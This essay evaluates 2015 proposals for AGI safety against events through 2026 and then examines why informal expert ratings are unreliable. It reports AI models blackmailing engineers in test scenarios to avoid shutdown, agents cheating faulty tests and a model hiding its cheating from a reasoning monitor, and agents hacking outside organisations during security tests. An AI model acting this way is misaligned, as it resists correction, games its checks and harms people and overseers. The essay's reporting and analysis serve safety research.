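The verdicts that Sotala and Yampolskiy published in 2015, and the labels that Turchin added, are harder to check than a forecast about what Congress will do, because most came without a date or a measure of success. We can still test some of them against the eleven years of events since 2015, provided that each test measures what the verdict or label claimed.

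If developers use a method widely, it is feasible, at least on the systems they have. Wide use does not show that the method reduces the risk much, let alone enough, because companies also adopt methods that are merely cheap or convenient. A lack of adoption is not good evidence of infeasibility either, since governments and companies may fail to do things that are well within their power.

| Response | Verdict in 2015 | What would count against the verdict | Can events up to 2026 test it? |
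| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | Not workable (survey) | A very capable AGI that stays safe because of it | Partly |
| AI constitution | Promising (Turchin) | Research that never improves behaviour | Partly |
| Oracle AI | Unlikely to remain a pure oracle for long (survey) | Developers who limit their best systems to answering questions | Yes |
| Limits on self-improvement | Promising (Turchin) | Research that never produces a usable limit | Barely |
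| Regulation of AGI | Unlikely in the near future, but worth supporting (survey) | An early law on AGI | Yes |
| Ban on AGI | Not viable (survey) | A ban that lasts | Barely |

Only the remarks about oracles and the timing of regulation clearly predicted something that could have happened by now, and even those contain phrases like "near future" instead of dates. The verdicts about safety concerned AGI, and people disagree about whether current systems qualify. A method that works on today's models may therefore not have been tested on the kind of system the survey was about.

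### Reinforcement learning

Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected reinforcement learning because it depends on people keeping control of the reward, but developers went on to make it a standard way of training AI behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains its Claude models on documents about the values they should have, on examples of good answers to hard questions, and with reinforcement learning in many different settings. All three kinds of training make the models less likely to misbehave in the company's tests.

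In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose, he would probably take the coherent extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus over that of a median human. But he is still very worried about the alignment of future models.

The survey's general objection was that a system trained by rewards might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Something like this happened with Claude 4, which, like models from other companies, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude's behaviour largely to its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. That had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but the good behaviour did not carry over to situations in which the model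 could act. When Anthropic added descriptions of tools to the training exercises, misbehaviour fell substantially, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. Sotala and Yampolskiy anticipated this kind of failure but did not consider that more varied training of the same sort might reduce it.

Their other objection was that a reinforcement learner will maximise its reward in any way it can. Researchers now study this as "reward hacking", which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty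 test, which its instructions forbade.

Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests was acceptable. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94 percent cheated. Catching the cheats offered limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record also cheated.

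Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so models trained partly by reinforcement learning do not inevitably hack rewards in this way. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

The experiments used finished models without further training, so they document models gaming automated checks but do not show that reinforcement learning caused it. Earlier research that Vaid cites is closer to the concern raised in the survey. A monitor read a model's reasoning for signs of cheating, and the monitor's findings counted towards the model's reward. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed its intention.

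The 2015 verdict on reinforcement learning was wrong if "workable" means able to produce useful and mostly well-behaved systems at today's level of capability. It may still be right about systems too capable for people to supervise. The survey's more qualified verdict on confinement would also have suited reinforcement learning.

### A constitution for AI

Turchin labeled the idea of an AI constitution "promising", and Anthropic has used one for several years. An early version was a list of principles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* explains that the model learned to criticise and revise its own answers using these principles, and that an AI also used them to evaluate answers. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) notes that this version focused on explicit principles rather than judgement about particular situations. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer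 constitution. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss how the company uses the new document, which has about 20,000 words, in both reinforcement learning and supervised learning, where a model learns from examples.

Anthropic has moved further from the kind of legal code Turchin had in mind, so the success or failure of its approach only loosely tests his proposal. The change was possible because language models can work with ordinary language, so a developer can train one on a principle as vague as Asimov's laws by adding many examples of how to apply it.

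The best evidence about whether this works comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training. They then tested how often it did something unethical, such as blackmailing someone or sabotaging research, when this would help it reach its goal. Training text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
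| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 22 percent |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15 percent |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | 3 percent |
| Examples of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About zero |

The advice was least like the test, since a human faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk about it. But it worked at least as well as the other kinds with a tenth of the text or less, and it also improved behaviour on a broader assessment. Training on cases like the test improved behaviour elsewhere less. Such training is dangerous because it can make a model look safe on the test developers rely on without making it much safer in general.

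To produce the advice, Claude wrote a response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. This suggests that the constitution made a large difference, although some of the benefit may have come from giving Claude a second attempt. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. That is a big improvement, but the remaining rate is still too high for the model to be trusted.

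Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, gives a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AIs have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden. It is also becoming harder to see why models behave as they do. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more of what it is doing.

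These two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found some training methods that carried over to new situations, but they worked on older models in a particular family of tests. Lindsey describes how alignment training has often turned out across Anthropic's work with newer and more capable models. Poor generalisation is one of his team's arguments for studying the inner workings of models, but a company has little reason to exaggerate the failures of its own training.

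Anthropic's announcement of the new constitution, which two employees shared online, warned that Claude might not always live up to it (Zac and Drake, in *Claude's new constitution*). Turchin's verdict of "promising" has held up reasonably well, because it meant only that the idea deserved more research, and the research has found ways to make it work better. A claim that a constitution makes an AI safe would not have held up.

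### Oracles and agents

Sotala and Yampolskiy predicted that owners would soon turn an oracle into an agent because an agent would be more useful. The early chat assistants were roughly like oracles, since they mostly answered questions and left people to act on the answers. Companies then gave them tools, and in November 2026 Vaid described agents that plan and act with little human direction as ubiquitous in modern work.

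The survey correctly predicted the change but expected competition in finance and warfare to drive it. Writing software has become one of the main uses. Any company could have sold a model without tools, so the obstacle to Oracle AI was commercial.

Agents have also caused the kind of trouble that a pure oracle could not cause directly. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents from 2026:

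- In July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, an AI startup, with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.
- Later that month, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.
- In August, Meta's AI hacked a company after a mistake in the setup of a security test gave it access to the internet.
- In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini AI had hacked three companies in May, also during a security test.

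Some of these incidents were also failures of confinement, since the tests were supposed to stay within limits, but they don't prove that the models had bad goals. Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. It later walked this back, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

It is less clear whether oracles were a useful "stepping stone" to safe agents, as hoped in the survey. Developers had years to study how models behave in conversation before agents became common. But the blackmail by Claude 4 showed that safety training in chats could fail once a model had tools. Oracles helped less than expected because acting in the world raised problems that answering questions had not.

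Events up to 2026 do not resolve Turchin's 2015 verdict of "may be" on Oracle AI, because no group of leading developers kept its systems as oracles long enough to test the idea.

### Limits on self-improvement

Turchin's "promising" label for limits on self-improvement and the survey's doubts about them both mainly concerned an AGI that rewrites itself. In 2026, the more pressing form of self-improvement is AI that does a growing share of the work of building the next AI. thezvi reports Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms of Anthropic, which includes the fact that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. A restriction inside the model would do little about this if people keep asking the model to help them build a better one.

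Many people in the industry now want limits. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, calling on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out proposals for legislation. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that they include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, and limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help develop more capable ones.

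In the essay itself, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. If each new model takes nine months, an extra three months slows progress by a quarter. If AI cuts the nine months to one, the same wait makes each step take four months instead of one. However fast the AIs work, there can be no more than

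365 / 90 ≈ 4

steps a year. This could help to keep a takeoff soft, but only if developers cannot avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into many small ones.

Anthropic has also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. The delay shows that a leading company can choose to slow down for at least six weeks. Mathur notes that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

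Competition may also weaken such limits, as Sotala and Yampolskiy warned. Calvin also objects that Anthropic's latest safety policy abandons the company's earlier commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Anthropic might still choose to stop, but it has not committed to doing so.

So far, support for limits on self-improvement consists of requests, proposals and one short delay. No law requires AI companies to limit self-improvement, and nobody has shown that a limit would hold against determined developers or a very capable AI. Turchin's label is hard to fault, because the open letter itself calls for more research and development, but the letter is not evidence that the limits work.

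### Regulation and bans

The survey's forecast that AGI regulation was "unlikely in the near future" held for several years. California's SB 53 became law only in 2025. Sotala and Yampolskiy's reason was that mainstream academics did not consider AGI a serious threat. That explanation is weaker now that so many people who build AI are calling for regulation. Other obstacles the survey listed, such as lobbying and rivalry between countries, have probably become more important.

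The US has no general federal law on advanced AI, but the government does intervene in releases. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how this developed. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly said it created no licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

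Sriram Krishnan, then leaving his post as a White House AI adviser, said Donald Trump would never set up a formal licensing regime. In *AI #176 Part 2*, thezvi objects that the alternative is an opaque process in which companies depend on the administration's whims. If so, the government has taken on some of the power of licensing without publishing standards that companies could use to comply and outsiders could use to judge whether the controls reduce the risk.

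In September, technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that it provides for four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." (This "constitution" is an agreement among companies and has nothing to do with the documents that developers use to train models.)

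Congress is considering stronger proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to begin. None had become law by early December.

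The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law either. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That ban resembles what Ray Kurzweil called "fine-grained relinquishment", which means banning only the dangerous parts of a technology. Sotala and Yampolskiy mentioned Kurzweil's idea but did not judge it separately when they dismissed relinquishment as a whole.

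The absence of a ban is consistent with the survey's view that bans are not viable, but it is weak evidence because few politicians tried to pass one for most of the past eleven years. The bill shows that a ban now has some political support. The survey's main doubt was whether a ban could last, which nobody can test until a country adopts one.

In the passage that KTVU quotes, Amodei also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Yet he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He thus implies that his company could stop, so his claim of infeasibility makes more sense as a prediction that other companies and countries would not.

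### The RAND panel's forecast

The experts whom Romanosky and colleagues consulted in early 2025 thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years. The government had adopted none by December 2026, but less than two years of that period had passed.

A simple calculation shows how little this reveals. Suppose one forecaster gives such a law a 10 percent chance within ten years and another gives it a 60 percent chance. If the chance is the same each year, the probability of seeing no law in the first two years is

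(1 − p)^(2/10)

where p is the chance within ten years. This comes to 0.98 for the first forecaster and 0.83 for the second. Both should therefore have expected no law by now, and its absence favours the first by a factor of only about 1.2. In reality the chance probably varies from year to year, and the bills before Congress may have raised it.

The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models does not contradict the forecast, because it was a brief action against one company and not a comprehensive measure. But it fits badly with the panel's rating of government restrictions on particular actors as among the least promising kinds of measure, since the government imposed one less than a year and a half later. The experts may have considered such restrictions undesirable as well as unlikely, so the event counts against their rating only to the extent that it was a prediction about adoption.

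Voluntary safety standards, which the panel rated among the most promising measures, have done well on adoption. Large companies signed the White House accord, for example, within two years of the study. To judge whether the accord also works, outsiders would need to know whether its audits ever lead a company to delay or change a model it would otherwise have released.

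## Why informal ratings are unreliable and what improves them

People who rate responses informally seldom set a clear test, such as whether the White House accord's audits ever hold back a model. They call a response "promising" without saying what that means, by when they expect results, or under what conditions.

### Words without definitions or dates

To rate a response, a person has to form an opinion of it and then turn that opinion into a word or a number. Two people with the same opinion may still choose different words.

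A clear example comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which asks scientists to score grant applications. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated this process with 25 applications and 43 reviewers, who all had the same instructions. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Pier explains that each reviewer was consistent in turning weaknesses into scores, but that different reviewers did it differently. An application might do well with one reviewer and badly with another, even if both noticed the same three weaknesses.

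These reviewers shared a numerical scale. Sotala and Yampolskiy used none, and Turchin's four labels do not form one, so the 2015 verdicts are even harder to interpret.

Without a date, a rating is almost impossible to refute. Suppose someone wrote in 2015 that value learning would work. If it still doesn't work in 2026, they can say it needs more time, and say the same in 2036. But a prediction that it will work by the end of 2030 can turn out to be wrong.

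Unstated conditions also make ratings hard to check. A person who calls confinement promising may have a cautious developer and a soft takeoff in mind. If confinement fails at a careless company, they can reply that they never meant careless companies. They may be sincere, but nobody has learned anything about their judgement. This is one reason so few of the 2015 verdicts could be checked against later events.

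### How much agreement is more than luck?

Two people rating the same proposals would sometimes agree even if they assigned their labels at random. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much two raters agree after correcting for this chance agreement.

In an invented example, two raters judge 20 proposals:

| | Rater B: promising | Rater B: not promising |
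| --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A: promising | 4 | 3 |
| Rater A: not promising | 3 | 10 |

They agree on 14 of the 20, so their observed agreement is 0.70. Each of them calls 7 proposals promising (0.35 of the total) and 13 not promising (0.65). If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed this often:

chance agreement = 0.35 × 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.545

Kappa compares how far they exceeded chance with how far they could have exceeded it:

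kappa = (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.34

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These raters agreed 70 percent of the time, but that is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A widely used convention informally labels kappa values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair".

Kappa can also mislead. Suppose two other raters both reject the same 18 of 20 proposals, and each calls a different one of the remaining two promising. They agree 90 percent of the time, but because both reject nearly everything, the agreement expected by chance is 90.5 percent, and kappa is slightly below zero. Reports of kappa should therefore include the table of ratings behind it. Basic kappa also treats all disagreements as equally serious. A weighted version can count large disagreements more than small ones, but only if the labels have an order,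 and Turchin's don't.

A high kappa doesn't show that the raters are right, because two people who have read the same essays may make the same mistakes. A kappa for the two 2015 ratings, for instance, would partly measure the survey's influence on Turchin.

### Evidence from grant reviews

Pier and colleagues found no agreement among their reviewers about the quality of the applications, in either the scores or the written critiques. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

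This result is less damning than it sounds. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, NIH had eventually funded every application in the experiment, some immediately and others after revision. The reviewers were comparing good applications with excellent ones. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, warn against reading too much into a reliability of zero when all the proposals are of high quality. The reason lies in how statisticians define reliability:

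reliability = variance between proposals / (variance between proposals + variance between raters)

Reliability is the variance between proposals divided by the sum of that variance and the variance between raters, which measures how much scores for the same proposal differ. If the variance between proposals is 1 and the variance between raters is 3, reliability is 1/4, or 0.25. If removing the weaker proposals lowers the variance between proposals to 0.2, reliability drops to 0.2/3.2, or about 0.06, although the raters disagree no more than before.

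The experiment is therefore good evidence that reviewers struggle to rank strong proposals, but weak evidence about whether they can recognise bad ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* similarly reports that pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application deserved funding in 81 to 82 percent of cases for poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent for the top ones. The exact figures depend on where the researchers set the funding cutoff.

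People who rate responses to AGI risk probably face the same difficulty. It should be easier to agree that Asimov's laws will not make an AGI safe than to agree on whether value learning is more promising than a human-like architecture. But funders mostly need help with the second kind of question, because they have already discarded the hopeless options.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, drew on a much larger set of 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, so less than a third of the variation in scores came from differences between the applications. Averaging several independent reviews helps, and a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of n reviews when a single review has reliability r:

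reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

At the Norwegian Research Council's r of 0.23, three reviewers give a reliability of about 0.47, and 11 are needed to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good". The other funders would need between 8 and 14. If ratings of AGI responses are about as noisy as these reviews, a map made by one rater is very unreliable, and so are the panel scores based on three people.

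Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1 percent of the variation in disagreement, so funders could remove little of it by correcting for unusually harsh or generous reviewers. Most of the variation depended on the application, or on how a particular reviewer reacted to a particular application. Hesselberg and colleagues therefore doubt that retraining reviewers would achieve much. They expect clearer criteria and more structured reviews to help more, though still only a little.

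They had also predicted that specialists would agree with one another more than general panel members did, but specialists disagreed about 15 percent more. Specialists may notice more of the questions on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the hardest applications. So disagreement among AI safety researchers about a method doesn't prove that they don't understand it.

Adding more raters would not remove the bias that can arise when specialists rate their own field. Averaging reduces errors that vary from person to person, but not errors that the raters share. If 50 people had all spent years on formal verification, their average rating of its feasibility could be very stable and still too high.

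Agreement matters mainly because it is easy to measure, but funders want accuracy. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* states its main finding in its title. The study is only a partial test of the reviewers, because nobody can observe what rejected projects would have produced.

### Guessing which gym programme works

A large experiment on exercise is closer to the problem of rating responses, because it compared many methods for reaching the same goal. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, Milkman, Gromet and colleagues tested 54 four-week programmes meant to get members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Thirty scientists, working in small teams, designed the programmes, and 61,293 members took part. About 45 percent of the programmes worked, raising weekly gym visits by 9 to 27 percent. Only 8 percent of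 the 54 had a detectable effect after the four weeks ended. The most successful programme gave people a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout.

Collins (2024), in *What we learn when we test everything*, describes how impartial judges tried to predict which programmes would do best. The judges included behavioural practitioners, public health academics and members of the public. They overestimated the effects, and their predictions were unrelated to the results.

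Part of this failure may be due to imprecise measurement, since each programme had little more than 1,000 people. Collins points out that the experiment could not distinguish the top programme from about half of the others. Even a judge with perfect insight would have disagreed with much of the published order. But imprecise measurement doesn't explain why the judges expected the programmes to work so much better than they did.

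The judges had advantages that raters of AGI responses lack. People have long tried to get one another to exercise, and the outcome was only four weeks away. If specialists do badly under those conditions, it is hard to be confident in how they rank methods for controlling machines that haven't been built.

Instead of guessing which methods work, researchers can test many side by side. AI developers can do this with training methods, as Anthropic did when it compared several kinds of extra training for Claude. But *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) acknowledges that researchers can't easily assign laws or policies at random, and gives international treaties as an example of a solution that such experiments may miss. Most societal proposals can't be tested this way for the same reason.

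Duckworth and Milkman also warn about the "winner's curse". The method that ranks first in a large comparison has usually benefited from luck as well as merit, so its measured effect is probably too high. For the same reason, the research area that ranks first in a survey of experts is probably rated too highly.

### Safeguards that people rate one at a time

Most raters judge each response by itself, but many people who propose safeguards intend them to work together. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), for example, reports that experts on AI and biology converged on layered defences, with safeguards in AI models and screening by companies that make DNA to order. How well a combination works depends on whether its safeguards fail at the same time, which separate ratings leave out.

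Suppose that safeguards A and B each fail 10 percent of the time. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails)

where the last term is the chance that B fails given that A has failed. If their failures are independent, this is still 10 percent, and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time. If B always fails when A does, both fail 10 percent of the time, and B adds nothing.

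Realistic cases often lie between these extremes because of a shared cause. Imagine that A is a filter on an AI's outputs and B is a team of human monitors. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the AI is clever enough to fool both, and that each otherwise fails independently about 5.3 percent of the time, which makes 10 percent in total. The chance that both fail is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

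or more than five times the figure for independent failures. A third safeguard with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 5.0 percent, whereas three independent safeguards would all fail together only 0.1 percent of the time. Adding layers cannot push the risk below 5 percent unless one of them can stop an AI that fools the others.

As a result, the best safeguard to add may not be the one with the best individual rating. These numbers are also invented:

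| Addition to A | Fails alone | Fails when A has failed | A and the addition both fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 10 percent | 80 percent | 8 percent |
| C | 30 percent | 30 percent | 3 percent |

Safeguard B is three times as reliable as safeguard C, so a rater judging each separately would prefer B. But someone who already had safeguard A should choose C. Two safeguards can even fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, provided each is strongest where the other is weak.

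Institutions can fail together too. The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-makers. Saeri and colleagues point out that competition gives developers a reason to take fewer precautions and to press governments for weaker rules. Company safeguards and regulation might therefore weaken at the same time rather than compensate for each other. A survey that rated them separately, then treated them as independent layers, would overestimate their combined protection.

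### Ratings that nobody checks, and ratings that come true

People get better at forecasting when they can compare their forecasts with what happened. Someone who rated the AGI Nanny in 2015 has had no outcome to compare their rating with, though reading and arguing about the idea may have made them more confident since then.

A rating can also change the thing it describes. Suppose a treaty to limit AI has a 30 percent chance of being signed if campaign groups work hard for it and a 2 percent chance if they don't. An expert announces that the treaty is politically infeasible. The groups believe this and work on something else, the treaty fails, and the expert appears to have been right. A forecast of 30 percent would have been just as accurate if it had led the groups to campaign for the treaty.

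A low feasibility rating can be self-fulfilling. Researchers may avoid a technical method because of its reputation, so it remains undeveloped. Similarly, if members of Congress voted against mandatory audits because the RAND panel had rated the audits low, they would help make the panel's forecast come true. Sometimes a gloomy forecast has the opposite effect, because it alarms a measure's supporters into organising. It is hard to say how common either effect is, because nobody can see what people would have done without the rating.

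Raters can avoid much of this problem by giving two probabilities, one assuming people make a serious effort and one assuming they don't. In the treaty example, campaigners who saw both numbers would know that their work could raise the chance by 28 percentage points, and could use that to decide whether 30 percent was still too low.

### In defence of informal ratings

Informal ratings take little effort. Two people, Sotala and Yampolskiy, covered thirteen branches of proposals. Saeri and colleagues needed 272 experts and three rounds of questions over three months to cover 24 risks, and they kept those risks broad because finer divisions would have overburdened the panel. If every new idea required a study of that size, most would never be rated.

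Informal ratings can also be less misleading than numbers. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that they named their favourite proposals in the hope of encouraging debate, and Turchin presented his labels as one person's views. Few readers would mistake either for a measurement, whereas an average score of 4.25 looks like one even if it comes from four people who spent a few seconds on the question.

Sometimes the evidence supports only an opinion. Nobody has built anything like Turchin's AI with a human emulation for a conscience, so a rater who gave it a 3 percent chance of working would know no more than one who wrote "may be". In such cases, the reasons for a rating are more useful than the rating itself. For example, a reader who disagrees with Sotala and Yampolskiy about regulation can still use their list of obstacles.

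This is a good defence of a first survey of an unfamiliar field. It is less convincing once people use the labels to distribute money or circulate them without the reasons. It also doesn't excuse faults that are easy to fix. Instead of rating confinement "marginal", for example, a rater could write that until 2030, at companies that use it carefully, confinement will probably stop most escapes by systems no more capable than their operators. That is still an informal opinion, but readers can argue with it and eventually check it.

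### Defined questions and repeated rounds

A question is well defined if everyone who knew the facts would accept the same answer. "Is a constitution for AI promising?" is not well defined. A better question is whether independent testers will find, by the end of 2028, that a model trained on a constitution breaks it in fewer than 1 percent of unfamiliar situations. This precision makes the question narrower. A model could pass the test and still be dangerous, so the answer would settle only part of what people wanted to know.

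Good definitions also take work. Saeri and colleagues tested their harm scale on six experts before the main study. They had planned to call a financial loss above $10 billion catastrophic, but raised the threshold to $100 billion because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the upper limit for "severe" losses at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fitted neither category. They also doubt that their examples of catastrophic harm are equally bad. A permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

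Even with careful definitions, the form of a question can change the ranking. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI came eighth. It came 20th when experts with relevant knowledge estimated how severe each risk would be.

The repeated rounds of a Delphi study can also clear up misunderstandings, and because responses are anonymous, nobody has to defer to a famous colleague. But raters can agree more without becoming more accurate. Carnes and Pier (2017) describe what happened when NIH-style reviewers discussed applications in panels. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

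| Whose scores they compared | Alpha |
| --- | --- |
| Individual reviewers before discussion | 0.08 |
| Reviewers in the same panel after discussion | 0.67 |
| Different panels after discussion | −0.05 |

Members of each panel had come to agree with one another, but not with members of other panels. Someone who watched only one panel would have thought that discussion had brought the reviewers closer to the truth. Delphi's anonymous written rounds should involve less social pressure, but participants still see what the majority thinks. Running two separate panels on the same questions and comparing their final answers would be a useful check.

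The rounds also don't remove every disagreement. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated how vulnerable various groups are to each risk. They reached consensus on 81 percent of the items typically rated "extremely vulnerable" but only 14 percent of those typically rated "moderately vulnerable". If ratings of responses follow the same pattern, middling labels like "marginal" will be the least dependable.

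Cost is the other obstacle. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) explores using large language models to produce structured risk estimates far more cheaply. However, copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them would not be equivalent to a hundred independent experts.

### Estimating the risk with and without a measure

Researchers can ask how large the risk would be with and without a measure, instead of asking how good the measure is. The difference is an estimate of how much the measure reduces the risk, in units that people can compare across measures.

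Saeri and colleagues asked experts to estimate the chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Proportional reduction |
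| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5 percent | 12 percent | About 45 percent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 percent | 12 percent | About 45 percent |
| Concentration of power | 18.0 percent | 11 percent | About 40 percent |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6 percent | 7 percent | About 60 percent |

The experts thought that sensible measures would help a great deal but would not be enough. Even with those measures, they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. The risk from races between developers falls the most in the last column, but it may not be the easiest to reduce. Saeri and colleagues say that their design cannot show whether a large fall means that a risk is easy to reduce or only that it started high and had further to fall. Using proportions corrects only roughly for the different starting points.

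A more basic limit is that Saeri and colleagues didn't tell the experts what the mitigations were. They kept the description short because they feared that details, such as a share of GDP, would sway the answers. They accept that one expert may have pictured strict licensing while another pictured better testing. The results therefore support doing something, but don't help in choosing between licensing and testing. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study of particular measures for that purpose.

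*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, names its measures. It summarises forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters, who estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

| Scenario | The median expert's estimate for 2028 |
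| --- | --- |
| No special assumptions | 0.3 percent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25 percent |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4 percent |

One safeguard was for AI companies to keep their leading models proprietary and protect them against "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions. The other was a law requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. AI raised the estimate by 0.95 percentage points, and the safeguards lowered it by 0.85, so the experts expected them to cancel about nine-tenths of the added risk. (This is approximate, because the difference between two medians isn't necessarily the median difference.)

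This is far more useful than "promising". Because the experts judged the safeguards together, they could also allow for the possibility that both would fail at once. But they were told to assume that the safeguards were in place, so their answers don't cover political feasibility. Suppose, as an invented figure, that governments and companies have a 30 percent chance of adopting both, and that the risk stays at 1.25 percent otherwise. The expected risk is then

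0.3 × 0.4 percent + 0.7 × 1.25 percent ≈ 1.0 percent

which is a much smaller improvement. The requirement for proprietary models would be particularly hard to meet now that capable open-weight models are available to anyone.

### Checking the experts

Estimates of rare disasters are very hard to check. An epidemic of this size would happen about once in 80 years at 1.25 percent a year, and about once in 250 years at 0.4 percent, so decades without one would barely help show which estimate is more accurate. Researchers can, however, ask about events that happen sooner.

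Some of the experts' shorter-term forecasts soon proved wrong. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

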